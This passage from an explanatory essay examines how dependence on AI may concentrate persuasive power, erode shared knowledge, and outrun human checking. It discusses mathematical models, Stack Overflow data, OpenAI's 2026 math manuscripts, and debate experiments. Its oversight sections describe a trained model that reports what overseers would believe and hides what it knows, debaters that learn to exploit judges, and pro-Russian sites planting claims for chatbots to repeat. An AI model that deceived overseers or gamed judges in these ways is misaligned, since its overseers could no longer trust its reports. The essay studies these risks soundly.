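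This kind of disempowerment differs from losing control of one's understanding. Someone with a false belief is disempowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense even if a friend could soon correct it. Both happen when a person stops asking anyone but an AI.

### Who could use this power

In most of these experiments, researchers decided what the AI should argue. Outside the laboratory, the company that runs a model decides, and a government may be able to decide for the company. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not solve this problem, because even if every political party used the same model, its owner could decide which positions it would argue for. Costello and colleagues expect that most of the models they tested would follow a developer's instructions to mislead the public, and would probably succeed.

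People have already tried to change what models say. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. That July, after an update added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and removed the instruction.

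Since August 2023, China has legally required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". The United States has used its purchasing power instead. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and officials have to decide what counts as neutral. The order doesn't dictate what companies may offer to the public, but a company that wants government contracts may give the public the same version to avoid maintaining two.

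AI companies can also influence governments. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that when a government buys AI for its own work, it also adopts the values the developers built in, which gives those developers some of the authority of elected officials.

Outsiders can try to influence a model by planting material for it to find. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles that few people read. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard had chosen claims it knew the network was spreading, and some of its questions were leading, so ordinary users would probably see the false claims much less often.

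Newspaper owners have always slanted the news, but they need editors and reporters to go along with it, and some of them will resign or talk to a rival paper. Anyone can also read the result, including critics. A search engine can bury a page, but it still sends readers to sites it didn't write. A chatbot's owner can change the answers for hundreds of millions of people with a few lines of text, and each user sees only their own conversation.

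### What holds it back

The Grok incidents were discovered quickly because Grok was posting in public and the changes were crude. xAI then promised to publish its system prompts, which makes changes to them harder to hide. But published prompts wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training, and a slight one in private answers could go unnoticed for much longer. Even where the law bans manipulation, the ban can't be enforced until someone detects it.

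Rival models make it easier to detect a slant. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories that Grok, Gemini and Claude would promote, so asking a second model would often have exposed the difference. This protection fails if people don't ask a second model, or if the models share a slant because their developers trained them on similar text or answer to the same government.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, limit their makers' control further. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer them. But the same freedom also helps people who want to mislead. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had an open model small enough to run on a laptop write several replies and send the one most likely to change the user's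 mind. This made it about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

Experience with AI may offer some protection too. Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Using AI often might teach people where it goes wrong, or sceptical people might be more likely to keep using it without being swayed. If the first explanation is right, growing reliance would make people somewhat harder to steer, at least while their use of AI grows faster than their trust in it.

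## Could shared knowledge shrink when everyone learns from the same models?

Shared knowledge could shrink even if nobody tried to steer what people believe. Knowledge collapse is a lasting fall in the amount or variety of shared human knowledge, caused by reliance on AI. Researchers can't run an experiment on a whole society, so most work on knowledge collapse uses mathematical models, which can prove what follows from a set of assumptions but not that the assumptions are true. There is also some field evidence, mostly from programmers who stopped asking each other questions in public.

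### Learning that also helps other people

The best-known model is in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a heart drug works, from context-specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. A good decision needs both. For example, a doctor who has noticed every symptom still can't treat a disease without understanding it.

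The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and also gains a little general medical knowledge that colleagues can use. Most of the benefit of that general knowledge goes to others, as it does when someone checks an AI's answers, so it doesn't affect how hard the doctor tries.

In the model, AI gives the doctor accurate advice about the individual case. This provides most of what the doctor would gain from their own effort, so the doctor makes less effort and colleagues learn less. General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so a community that stops adding to it gradually loses it.

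Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by how precise the community's beliefs are. Call this precision *X*. Let *E* be the precision that everyone's effort adds in one period, and *D* the uncertainty that a changing world adds. The next period's stock, *X*′, is then given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *D*

Suppose *D* is 0.1 and effort adds 5 to the stock of knowledge each period. The stock settles at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 0.2, which is 1/5. If AI permanently halved the effort, the stock would settle at about 3.9. But effort would fall further, because doctors who know less medicine gain less from examining a patient closely, and this would reduce the stock again.

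Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls. The critical value in the model is 4, at which a 10% fall in the return makes people cut their effort by about a third. If the elasticity is lower, general knowledge shrinks but settles at a positive level. If it is higher, general knowledge that drops below a tipping point keeps falling to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and above a threshold of accuracy, knowledge falls to zero wherever it started. The long-run stock of knowledge can drop suddenly at that threshold, so a society might get little warning.

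In the basic model, the AI's advice about individual cases stays just as accurate throughout the collapse, but it becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to act on it.

### Why more accurate AI can leave people worse off

Suppose doctors succeed only if they get both the general medicine and the particular patient right. At first they get the medicine right 95% of the time and the patient right 68% of the time, so they succeed 65% of the time. AI then raises their accuracy on the patient to 95%, but their accuracy on the medicine falls to 84% because they learn less. They now succeed 80% of the time. Even better AI raises their accuracy on the patient to 99.7%, but their accuracy on the medicine falls to 68%, so they succeed only 68% of the time.

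These numbers are invented, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the general pattern holds under a mild technical condition. Long-run welfare is highest at some limited level of AI accuracy and falls beyond it, even though each doctor still does best by using the AI. This happens because improving advice that is already good adds less and less, while each loss of general knowledge does more harm the less of it remains. The result doesn't require a high elasticity.

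They therefore propose that a regulator deliberately add noise to the AI's advice, in two phases:

1. Withhold the advice entirely until general knowledge has recovered. A society that still has enough general knowledge can skip this phase.
2. Allow the advice again, but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run.

The first phase seems to do little harm in the model because Acemoglu and colleagues judge a policy by average welfare over an endless future, which temporary losses don't affect. This measure leaves out the harm to patients who get worse treatment in the meantime. The second phase requires the regulator to be very precise. When elasticity is above 4 and very many people pool their knowledge, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse. A regulator who set the cap 25% too high could cause the collapse they were trying to prevent.

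Better sharing of what people learn is a safer remedy, because in the model it always raises welfare. It also raises the level of AI accuracy at which knowledge collapses, but in large communities, squaring the number of people who share would only about double that threshold.

### Would everyone stop learning at once?

Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in this model are all alike. In the model, each generation decides how hard to learn, acts once and leaves. In real communities, some experienced people teach and maintain standards because it is their job or because they care about those who come after them. They have little reason to stop just because AI gives advice on individual cases. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in hunter-gatherer societies keep providing for younger relatives after their childbearing years. If even a few such people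 kept adding general knowledge, it couldn't fall to zero.

An extension of the model partly supports her. Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady supply of new knowledge that doesn't depend on human effort, which AI might provide in games or formal proofs, where it can check its own discoveries. The stock of knowledge then can't fall to zero, but more accurate AI still lowers it, and it may settle at a low level. Robbins's grandmothers would also guarantee a minimum, but its size depends on how much they contribute. They also have to acquire their expertise first, so if newcomers learn less because of AI, there will be fewer expert grandmothers later.

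In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the collapse of knowledge depends on a high elasticity of effort, which they don't estimate. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that social media posts presented the model as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. Professional norms or curiosity may keep people learning even when they gain less from it. People may also spend the time AI saves them on harder problems, and so produce new knowledge for everyone. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if people did this systematically, the model's central mechanism would fail.

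They are right that collapse is conditional. A low elasticity removes the trap, but general knowledge still shrinks as AI improves, and it approaches zero if accuracy grows without limit.

The assumption I find hardest to accept is that AI supplies no general knowledge, since any chatbot will explain how a heart drug works.

 

Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting AI also help people pool what they know. Their result then holds only if pooling improves slowly enough compared with AI's advice.

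### When asking costs nothing

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies a puzzle that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Copying others is easier than learning for oneself, so it spreads until the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1. Finding out for oneself always works but takes effort equivalent to 0.3, which leaves 0.7. Asking an AI takes no effort, so its average value is the probability that the AI is right. If that is 90%, people switch to asking. But developers train the next AI on what people write, which includes answers they got from the last one. Facts keep changing while fewer people find out what is now true, so the AI becomes less accurate. People keep switching until it is right only 70% of the time. Asking and finding out are then worth the same, and everyone gets 0.7 on average, as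 they did before the AI existed.

Some people still have to find things out. Let *u* be the share of facts that change between one AI release and the next, and *f* the share of training text from people who found out for themselves. If copying introduces no errors of its own, the AI's accuracy *a* settles where

*a* = (1 − *u*)(*f* + (1 − *f*)*a*)

The second bracket adds together the text from people who found out the facts themselves, which is all correct, and the copied text, which is as accurate as the previous AI. Multiplying by 1 − *u* removes what has since become false. If 5% of facts change (*u* = 0.05) and *a* is 0.7, *f* is about 12%.

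The AI's long-run accuracy is 1 minus the cost of finding out an answer, as a fraction of the answer's value, so it is least accurate on the questions that are hardest to investigate. If finding out why the imaginary town's mill closed cost 60% of what the answer was worth, the AI would be right about such questions only 40% of the time.

This result depends on the simplifying assumptions that facts are independent of one another, asking is free, everyone faces the same costs, and people move to whichever option has the higher payoff. When Le spreads the cost of finding out evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff is 0.84 with the AI and 0.70 without it, because people with high learning costs gain and nobody loses. If people can check an answer at a cost of 0.05 and investigate only when it is wrong, the average payoff rises to about 0.93. Le has not tested any of this behaviour on real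 users.

The model may also be too optimistic, because people can only stop relying on a 70% accurate AI if they notice how often it is wrong. In the experiments with planted errors, many people didn't notice the errors. If people thought the AI was right 90% of the time when it was right only 60% of the time, they would keep asking it and end up worse off than before it existed.

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) find that AI can lower welfare even when people judge it correctly. In their model, pairs of people share the benefits of joint work, and AI gets worse as more people use it. AI helps with tasks that people wouldn't otherwise bother to do, such as routine transcription. But it always lowers welfare if people would have done the task anyway and heavy use degrades the AI so much that some go back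 to doing it themselves. With one set of their values, half the population ends up using AI and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Baumann and colleagues assume this degradation rather than measure it. AI models have improved a great deal since 2022 while their use has grown rapidly, so other improvements have so far outweighed any such effect.

### What copying loses

Andrew Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to humans (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). In his model, people can use AI, which is cheap but favours common views, or more expensive sources that also cover unusual ones. If most people choose AI, rare knowledge falls out of use even though libraries still hold it.

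AI models can lose rare knowledge in a similar way. Model collapse is the deterioration that occurs when developers train AI models on the output of earlier ones, though *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) says researchers have no agreed definition. Le demonstrated it with very simple language models. The first was trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and each later one was trained on text its predecessor had generated. After 12 generations, about four in five rare words had disappeared. Chance explains nearly all of this, because a word that happens to be missing from one generation's text can't return in the next.

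Fresh human text slowed the loss. When it made up 10% of each generation's training text, about half of the rare words survived, and at 50%, about 86% survived. When Le kept all the earlier text, no rare words disappeared. Such an archive protects old knowledge but doesn't record later changes.

Filtering generated text for quality can worsen the loss of rare words. In a test with a larger model, Le kept only the half of the generated text to which the model assigned the highest probability, and 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. Even this model was tiny by current standards, so the experiments show how the loss happens but not how much to expect in a commercial chatbot.

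Developers also can't solve the problem just by detecting AI-written text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time, then writes an article about them without its help. A detector wouldn't flag the article, even though ChatGPT chose the films. Writers who relied on Google's top results caused some of the same problem before, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

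### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, June 2025) uses a model to explain how a group could become certain of something false. In the model, people repeatedly observe some unknown quantity, and an AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats that report as independent evidence, even though it already includes their own view.

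In the town, a pharmacist who thinks a drug combination is probably safe might mention this to a chatbot. The next version learns from many such conversations and answers that the combination is probably safe. The pharmacist takes this as confirmation and becomes more confident. The version after that learns from more confident pharmacists, even though nobody has examined another patient.

Let *n* be the number of people, *p* the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *q* the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Lock-in occurs if

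*npq* > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in. Each pass through the feedback loop multiplies confidence, while new observations add to it only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh anything people see later. Below that threshold, the feedback dies out and beliefs converge on the truth. People tend to give each member of a large crowd less weight, so a huge population doesn't guarantee lock-in.

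The theorem proves less than it may seem to, because it counts any belief that isn't exactly right as "false". The group settles on something like an average of many early observations, so its belief may be only slightly wrong. The greater danger is that this belief would stay the same if the world changed. The model also leaves out fact-checking and conversations between people.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people who repeatedly consulted an authority. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano played both the people and the authority. The group ended up near one end of the range of opinion on all four topics. For example, the average answer on whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But real people might not converge this way, because the researchers had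 told the artificial people how much to trust the authority and a single AI played them all. The simulation also included no new evidence, so it couldn't test whether the beliefs would resist it.

To get evidence from real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models through a public website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in what users wrote, and found that it fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

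This is weak support for the hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and a new version might have changed what people used the site for. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe.

### One AI for everyone, or several local ones

The harm may depend on how many people learn from the same AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each make one honest but imprecise observation, then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. Ideally, the result would be a simple average of all the original observations. But if members of a large group mostly listen to each other, their observations get too much weight.

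An AI that learns from everyone's beliefs and reports back could correct this imbalance or make it worse. If it updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data reliably improve learning across the range of societies it might face. If it updates too quickly, none do, because it keeps relearning beliefs it has already influenced. Giving extra weight to a minority can help in a moderately divided society but backfire in a very divided one.

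In the model, local sources that learn from people who know about a topic, such as newspapers or community websites, improve learning in every society. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. For example, a town's newspaper might get its story about the local mill from former workers, while a global AI would mix their accounts with rumours from people who had never been there.

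The theorem still allows the global AI to do better on every other topic. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that the local sources learn from well-informed people, so part of those sources' advantage comes from this assumption.

### Fewer questions in public

The clearest field evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Anyone can read the answers, and AI developers have used the site to train models. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else sees the exchange.

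The original study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. After ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell significantly relative to these sites. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the published version found that questions fell by about a quarter within six months. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22% fewer answers after the release than before, but it had no comparison sites, so it can't show how much of the fall ChatGPT caused.

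Basic questions have declined most. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to classify questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years after it, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. These are shares, so the number of advanced questions still fell if the total dropped by more than 72%.

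Common topics also lost share to rare ones, the reverse of what happens in Peterson's model and in model collapse. People stop publicly asking questions that AI already answers well. This may do little harm at first, since the site already has answers to most basic questions. But a new programming tool raises basic questions that nobody has answered yet, and if people take those to a chatbot, the answers may never become public.

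The decline is good evidence that AI can reduce public sharing, which is one link in the knowledge-collapse model. It doesn't show that programmers know less or make less effort. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may now be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. If so, the knowledge still exists, but outsiders can no longer read or correct it, and AI companies may be able to learn from conversations that the public can't see.

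### Are people's ideas becoming more alike?

Experiments provide some evidence that people write more alike when they use AI. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that generative AI made individual writers more creative but made their work more similar. In Kosmyna's essay experiment, people who used ChatGPT also wrote more similar essays. Each writer may still have good reason to accept the AI's help, since someone who reads only one story can't see that many others resemble it.

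Similar writing doesn't prove similar beliefs, because two people can accept the same phrasing and still disagree. *Narrowing the Horizon* also notes that similar output is not a problem in itself.

A real convergence of beliefs can be an improvement. If everyone in a town comes to agree, correctly, that two drugs are dangerous together, their beliefs become less varied but more accurate. The loss of variety does harm when the shared belief is wrong and nobody is left to dispute it.

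## What happens when no human can check the answer?

A careful person could have caught most of the errors described so far. The pharmacist could have found the right answer in a handbook, and the puzzle about the bat and the ball needs only simple algebra. Dependence on AI is harder to escape when no one knows enough to check its answers, because then even sceptics can't tell a true answer from a convincing one. AI safety researchers had described this problem before ChatGPT existed, and mathematicians faced a version of it in the autumn of 2026.

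### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and it chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. Usually the footage looks good because the diamond is still there, but it also looks good if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. An AI that predicts this footage correctly has probably worked out that the diamond is gone. That information is "latent knowledge", which the AI uses but the people watching the screen don't have.

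The obvious remedy is to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, and to train it to answer truthfully. People would rate its answers, and training would adjust the model until it scored well. But two very different habits would earn top marks:

- Translation. The AI puts what it has worked out about the vault into words.
- Simulation. The AI works out what a person would conclude from the evidence, and gives that as its answer.

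Both usually give the same answer. They differ only when the evidence misleads people, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

Collecting more ratings doesn't favour translation over simulation, and any mistakes in the ratings favour simulation. Suppose people rate 10,000 answers and are right every time. Translation and simulation both score 10,000, and another 10,000 such ratings would leave them tied. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, training then does not favour telling the truth over telling people what they believe. Now suppose the footage fooled the raters in 100 of the cases. Translation would score 9,900, because the raters would mark it wrong each time it reported that the diamond was gone, while simulation would still score 10,000.

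The owner could stage some thefts and label those cases correctly. This would penalise an AI that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the best-informed person on the owner's staff. A new trick might still fool that person, and adding cameras or better experts would leave the same problem. Christiano and colleagues also consider favouring whichever habit needs the simpler program or less computation, but they describe cases where this would still favour simulation, such as when the AI's picture of the world is so unlike ours that translating it is harder than predicting what people will say.

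*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, presents this as a worst-case argument. The argument doesn't show that training usually produces simulation, and translation may turn out to be easier in practice. Today's sycophantic chatbots don't settle the question, because they may have no better information than the people they flatter.

Some researchers have tried to read a model's knowledge directly instead of asking for it. *Article Review* discusses one such attempt, by Burns and colleagues, and illustrates the need for it with a model that replies, in Danish, that it doesn't speak Danish. The method looks in the model's internal activity for something that behaves like belief, in that a statement and its negation can't both be likely. But the beliefs of a simulated person would also pass that test. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which describes a later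 project on the problem, reports that there is still no surefire way to recover what a model knows.

### 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be the field where this problem is easiest to avoid, because a computer can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with claimed results on open problems, produced by a model it had not released. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

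OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field. Seven seemed relevant, and only one of those was verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

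Experts can't quickly check the rest. If each of the 722 manuscripts took one person a month, checking them all would take 60 person-years, and major results often take longer than a month. Some are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not make sense of the paper. Lee asked ChatGPT about one high-profile result, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That answer is weak evidence, because OpenAI also makes ChatGPT, so it is hardly an independent check.

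The developer's confidence isn't a good substitute for expert review either. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, and experts later found a mistake in one solution OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

It would help to know more about the model's failures. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose a model solves 400 of them and writes a wrong proof that looks right for 5% of the other 3,600. Of its 580 apparent solutions, 180, or nearly a third, would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small error rate can matter when most attempts fail. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI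 to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. According to Infobae, he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs without Lean verification may contain serious errors.

### What a formal proof settles

If Lean accepts a complete proof with no added assumptions, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Readers still need to check the statement and its definitions, but not the argument. OpenAI had released ten earlier results this way in August 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the certificates spared readers from checking 249 pages of proofs.

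Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a claim because Lean has verified it is still "basically an appeal to authority". That is true for most readers, but Lean is an unusually safe authority. Anyone can rerun the check, and Lean doesn't share the language model's errors, so it counts as an independent check in the sense used here.

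People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so someone who forgot to exclude it would write a false statement, and an AI could "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept this because it does disprove the statement as written. *Formal Conjectures*, a library of unsolved problems written in Lean, asks its users to report and fix such "misformalisations".

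The computer may also have checked a different proof from the one people read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the accompanying computer-checked Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the result may well be true, but the Lean check is little evidence that the written proof is correct.

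Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That claim is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular translation is unreliable. A mathematician can still compare a formal definition with the one in ordinary prose and see that they match.

Lean can't check whether a result is new or important either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had only found existing solutions that the list's maintainer didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

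A checked proof may also leave mathematicians without an explanation. According to *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. If Lean verifies a proof like this, mathematicians can rule out errors without knowing why the result is true. They may then need the AI again for the next step, though they haven't lost control of their understanding in the sense defined earlier.

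Nobody outside a company can check a proof it keeps private. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, "exists" in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the 1,147-page proof is correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports.

The public also depends largely on OpenAI's own account of how much of the research its AI led. The company says most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). It is less clear who chose the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them and suspect the model did. It also reports that OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians' suspicion is right, AI has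 started to influence which mathematical questions get asked, though mathematicians still decide which answers to build on.

### Letting two AIs argue

People can't write most questions in Lean. For those questions, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker AI picks the winner. Developers would train the debaters to win, so if true arguments usually beat false ones, training would favour the truth. In the vault example, one AI might claim the diamond is safe, and the other would tell the judge to look for a picture in front of the camera.

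The proposal assumes that exposing a falsehood is easier than sustaining it, because the opponent needs to find only one flaw anywhere in the liar's argument. A false claim might rest on 1,024 steps, too many for a judge to read. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten choices a single step remains, and the judge checks only that one.

Debate fails if the opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake in the argument for it. Researchers call such arguments "obfuscated arguments" and have proposed more complicated rules for dealing with them. Like asking a second chatbot, debate does little about errors that both AIs share.

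Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the newest experiment with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. Each case paired a true statement with a false one. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

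Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% accuracy to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single AI adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The adviser argued for the false statement half the time, so any persuasive skill would have hurt accuracy about as often as it helped.

The 16-point gain after debate is less impressive than it looks, because the judges started at 41.3% and random guessing would have raised that to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, there were 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

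AI judges matter because people are too slow to judge every debate in training. As a judge, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small open model Gemma fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of three AI judges discuss the debates. When the judges were copies of one model, those in a correct minority gave up their view more often (26%) than those in a wrong minority (18%). Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. The evidence against that assumption is weak, because the researchers had told the AI judges what to believe about the general topic, and panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

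Debate did better in earlier experiments where the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to the review by Carro and colleagues. When researchers used debate to train models, some debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four methods of overseeing AI in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. But every method succeeded less often as the overseen AI became stronger relative to its overseer.

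All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because they needed the answers to score the judges. The experiments can show that debate helps people who know less than the researchers, but we can only extrapolate from them to cases where nobody knows the answer.

### Where checks are cheap

An independent check is cheap when testing an answer takes much less effort than finding it. Fields differ greatly in this respect.

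| Field | What people can check an answer against | What usually remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Lean | Whether the statement says what was meant |
| Software | Tests that run the program | Faults that no test covers |
| Laboratory science | A repeated experiment | What the result means |
| Medicine | What happens to patients | Rare or slow harms, and what suits one patient |
| History | Archives and witnesses | Causes, and events that left no record |
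| Politics | Laws, budgets and statistics | What another policy would have done |
| Ethics | Consistency, and the facts an argument relies on | Which values should count for more |

Someone who doubts a model's account of why a mill closed can look for the company's books. But even if the books show falling sales, no one can rerun the past to see whether the mill would have survived under a different owner. A voter has the same problem with a claim that a tax cut caused a recession. Historians and economists have ways to compare explanations, but these take time and leave room for honest disagreement.

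Answers to ethical questions are even harder to check. Two AIs could debate whether a town should close its only hospital to pay for schools, and each could expose the other's factual errors. But if the judge preferred the side that gave more weight to children, no later event would show whether the judge was right. For questions about values, people may not even agree on how "what the AI knows" differs from "what humans would believe".

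This difference also affects how developers train AI. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that developers combined language models with Lean partly because checking ordinary AI text by hand is slow and expensive. A model can practise proofs with Lean, whose verdict flattery can't change. On history, politics and ethics, training has to rely more on human approval, which can't distinguish translation from simulation. AI may therefore become reliable in mathematics long before anyone can say it is reliable on politics. But a voter who hears that a model has solved a famous problem may well trust its account of the tax cut too.

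## What would merging with AI consist of, and what exists today?

Someone who can't check an AI's answers from outside might hope to keep up by merging with it. People use "merge" to mean very different things. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that the merge had already started, citing phones, search engines and social media. Other people use the word to mean putting electrodes in the brain.

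Symbiosis here means a close working partnership in which the human and the AI can still be told apart and separated. In a merger, nobody can readily separate the human's thinking from the AI's any more. Either can happen with or without a brain implant. One person may use an implant just as others use a computer mouse, while another with no implant may be unable to say which of their opinions came from a chatbot.

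| Form | What it joins | Speed of the link | How to undo it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | A person and a separate computer | Typing, speaking and reading | Stop using it, if one can still do the work alone | Common |
| Extended mind | A person and an aid they always rely on | The same | Give up the aid, which may feel like losing some memory | Disputed for chatbots |
| One self-regulating unit | A person's attention and decisions, and an AI that adapts to them | The same, but the AI also filters what the person sees | Hard, because people may not know what the AI has changed | A theory |
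| Implant that reads | Brain cells and a computer | Up to about 10 bits per second in people | Switch it off, or remove it by surgery | In trials |
| Implant that writes | A computer and brain cells | Depends on the use | The same | Medical uses only |
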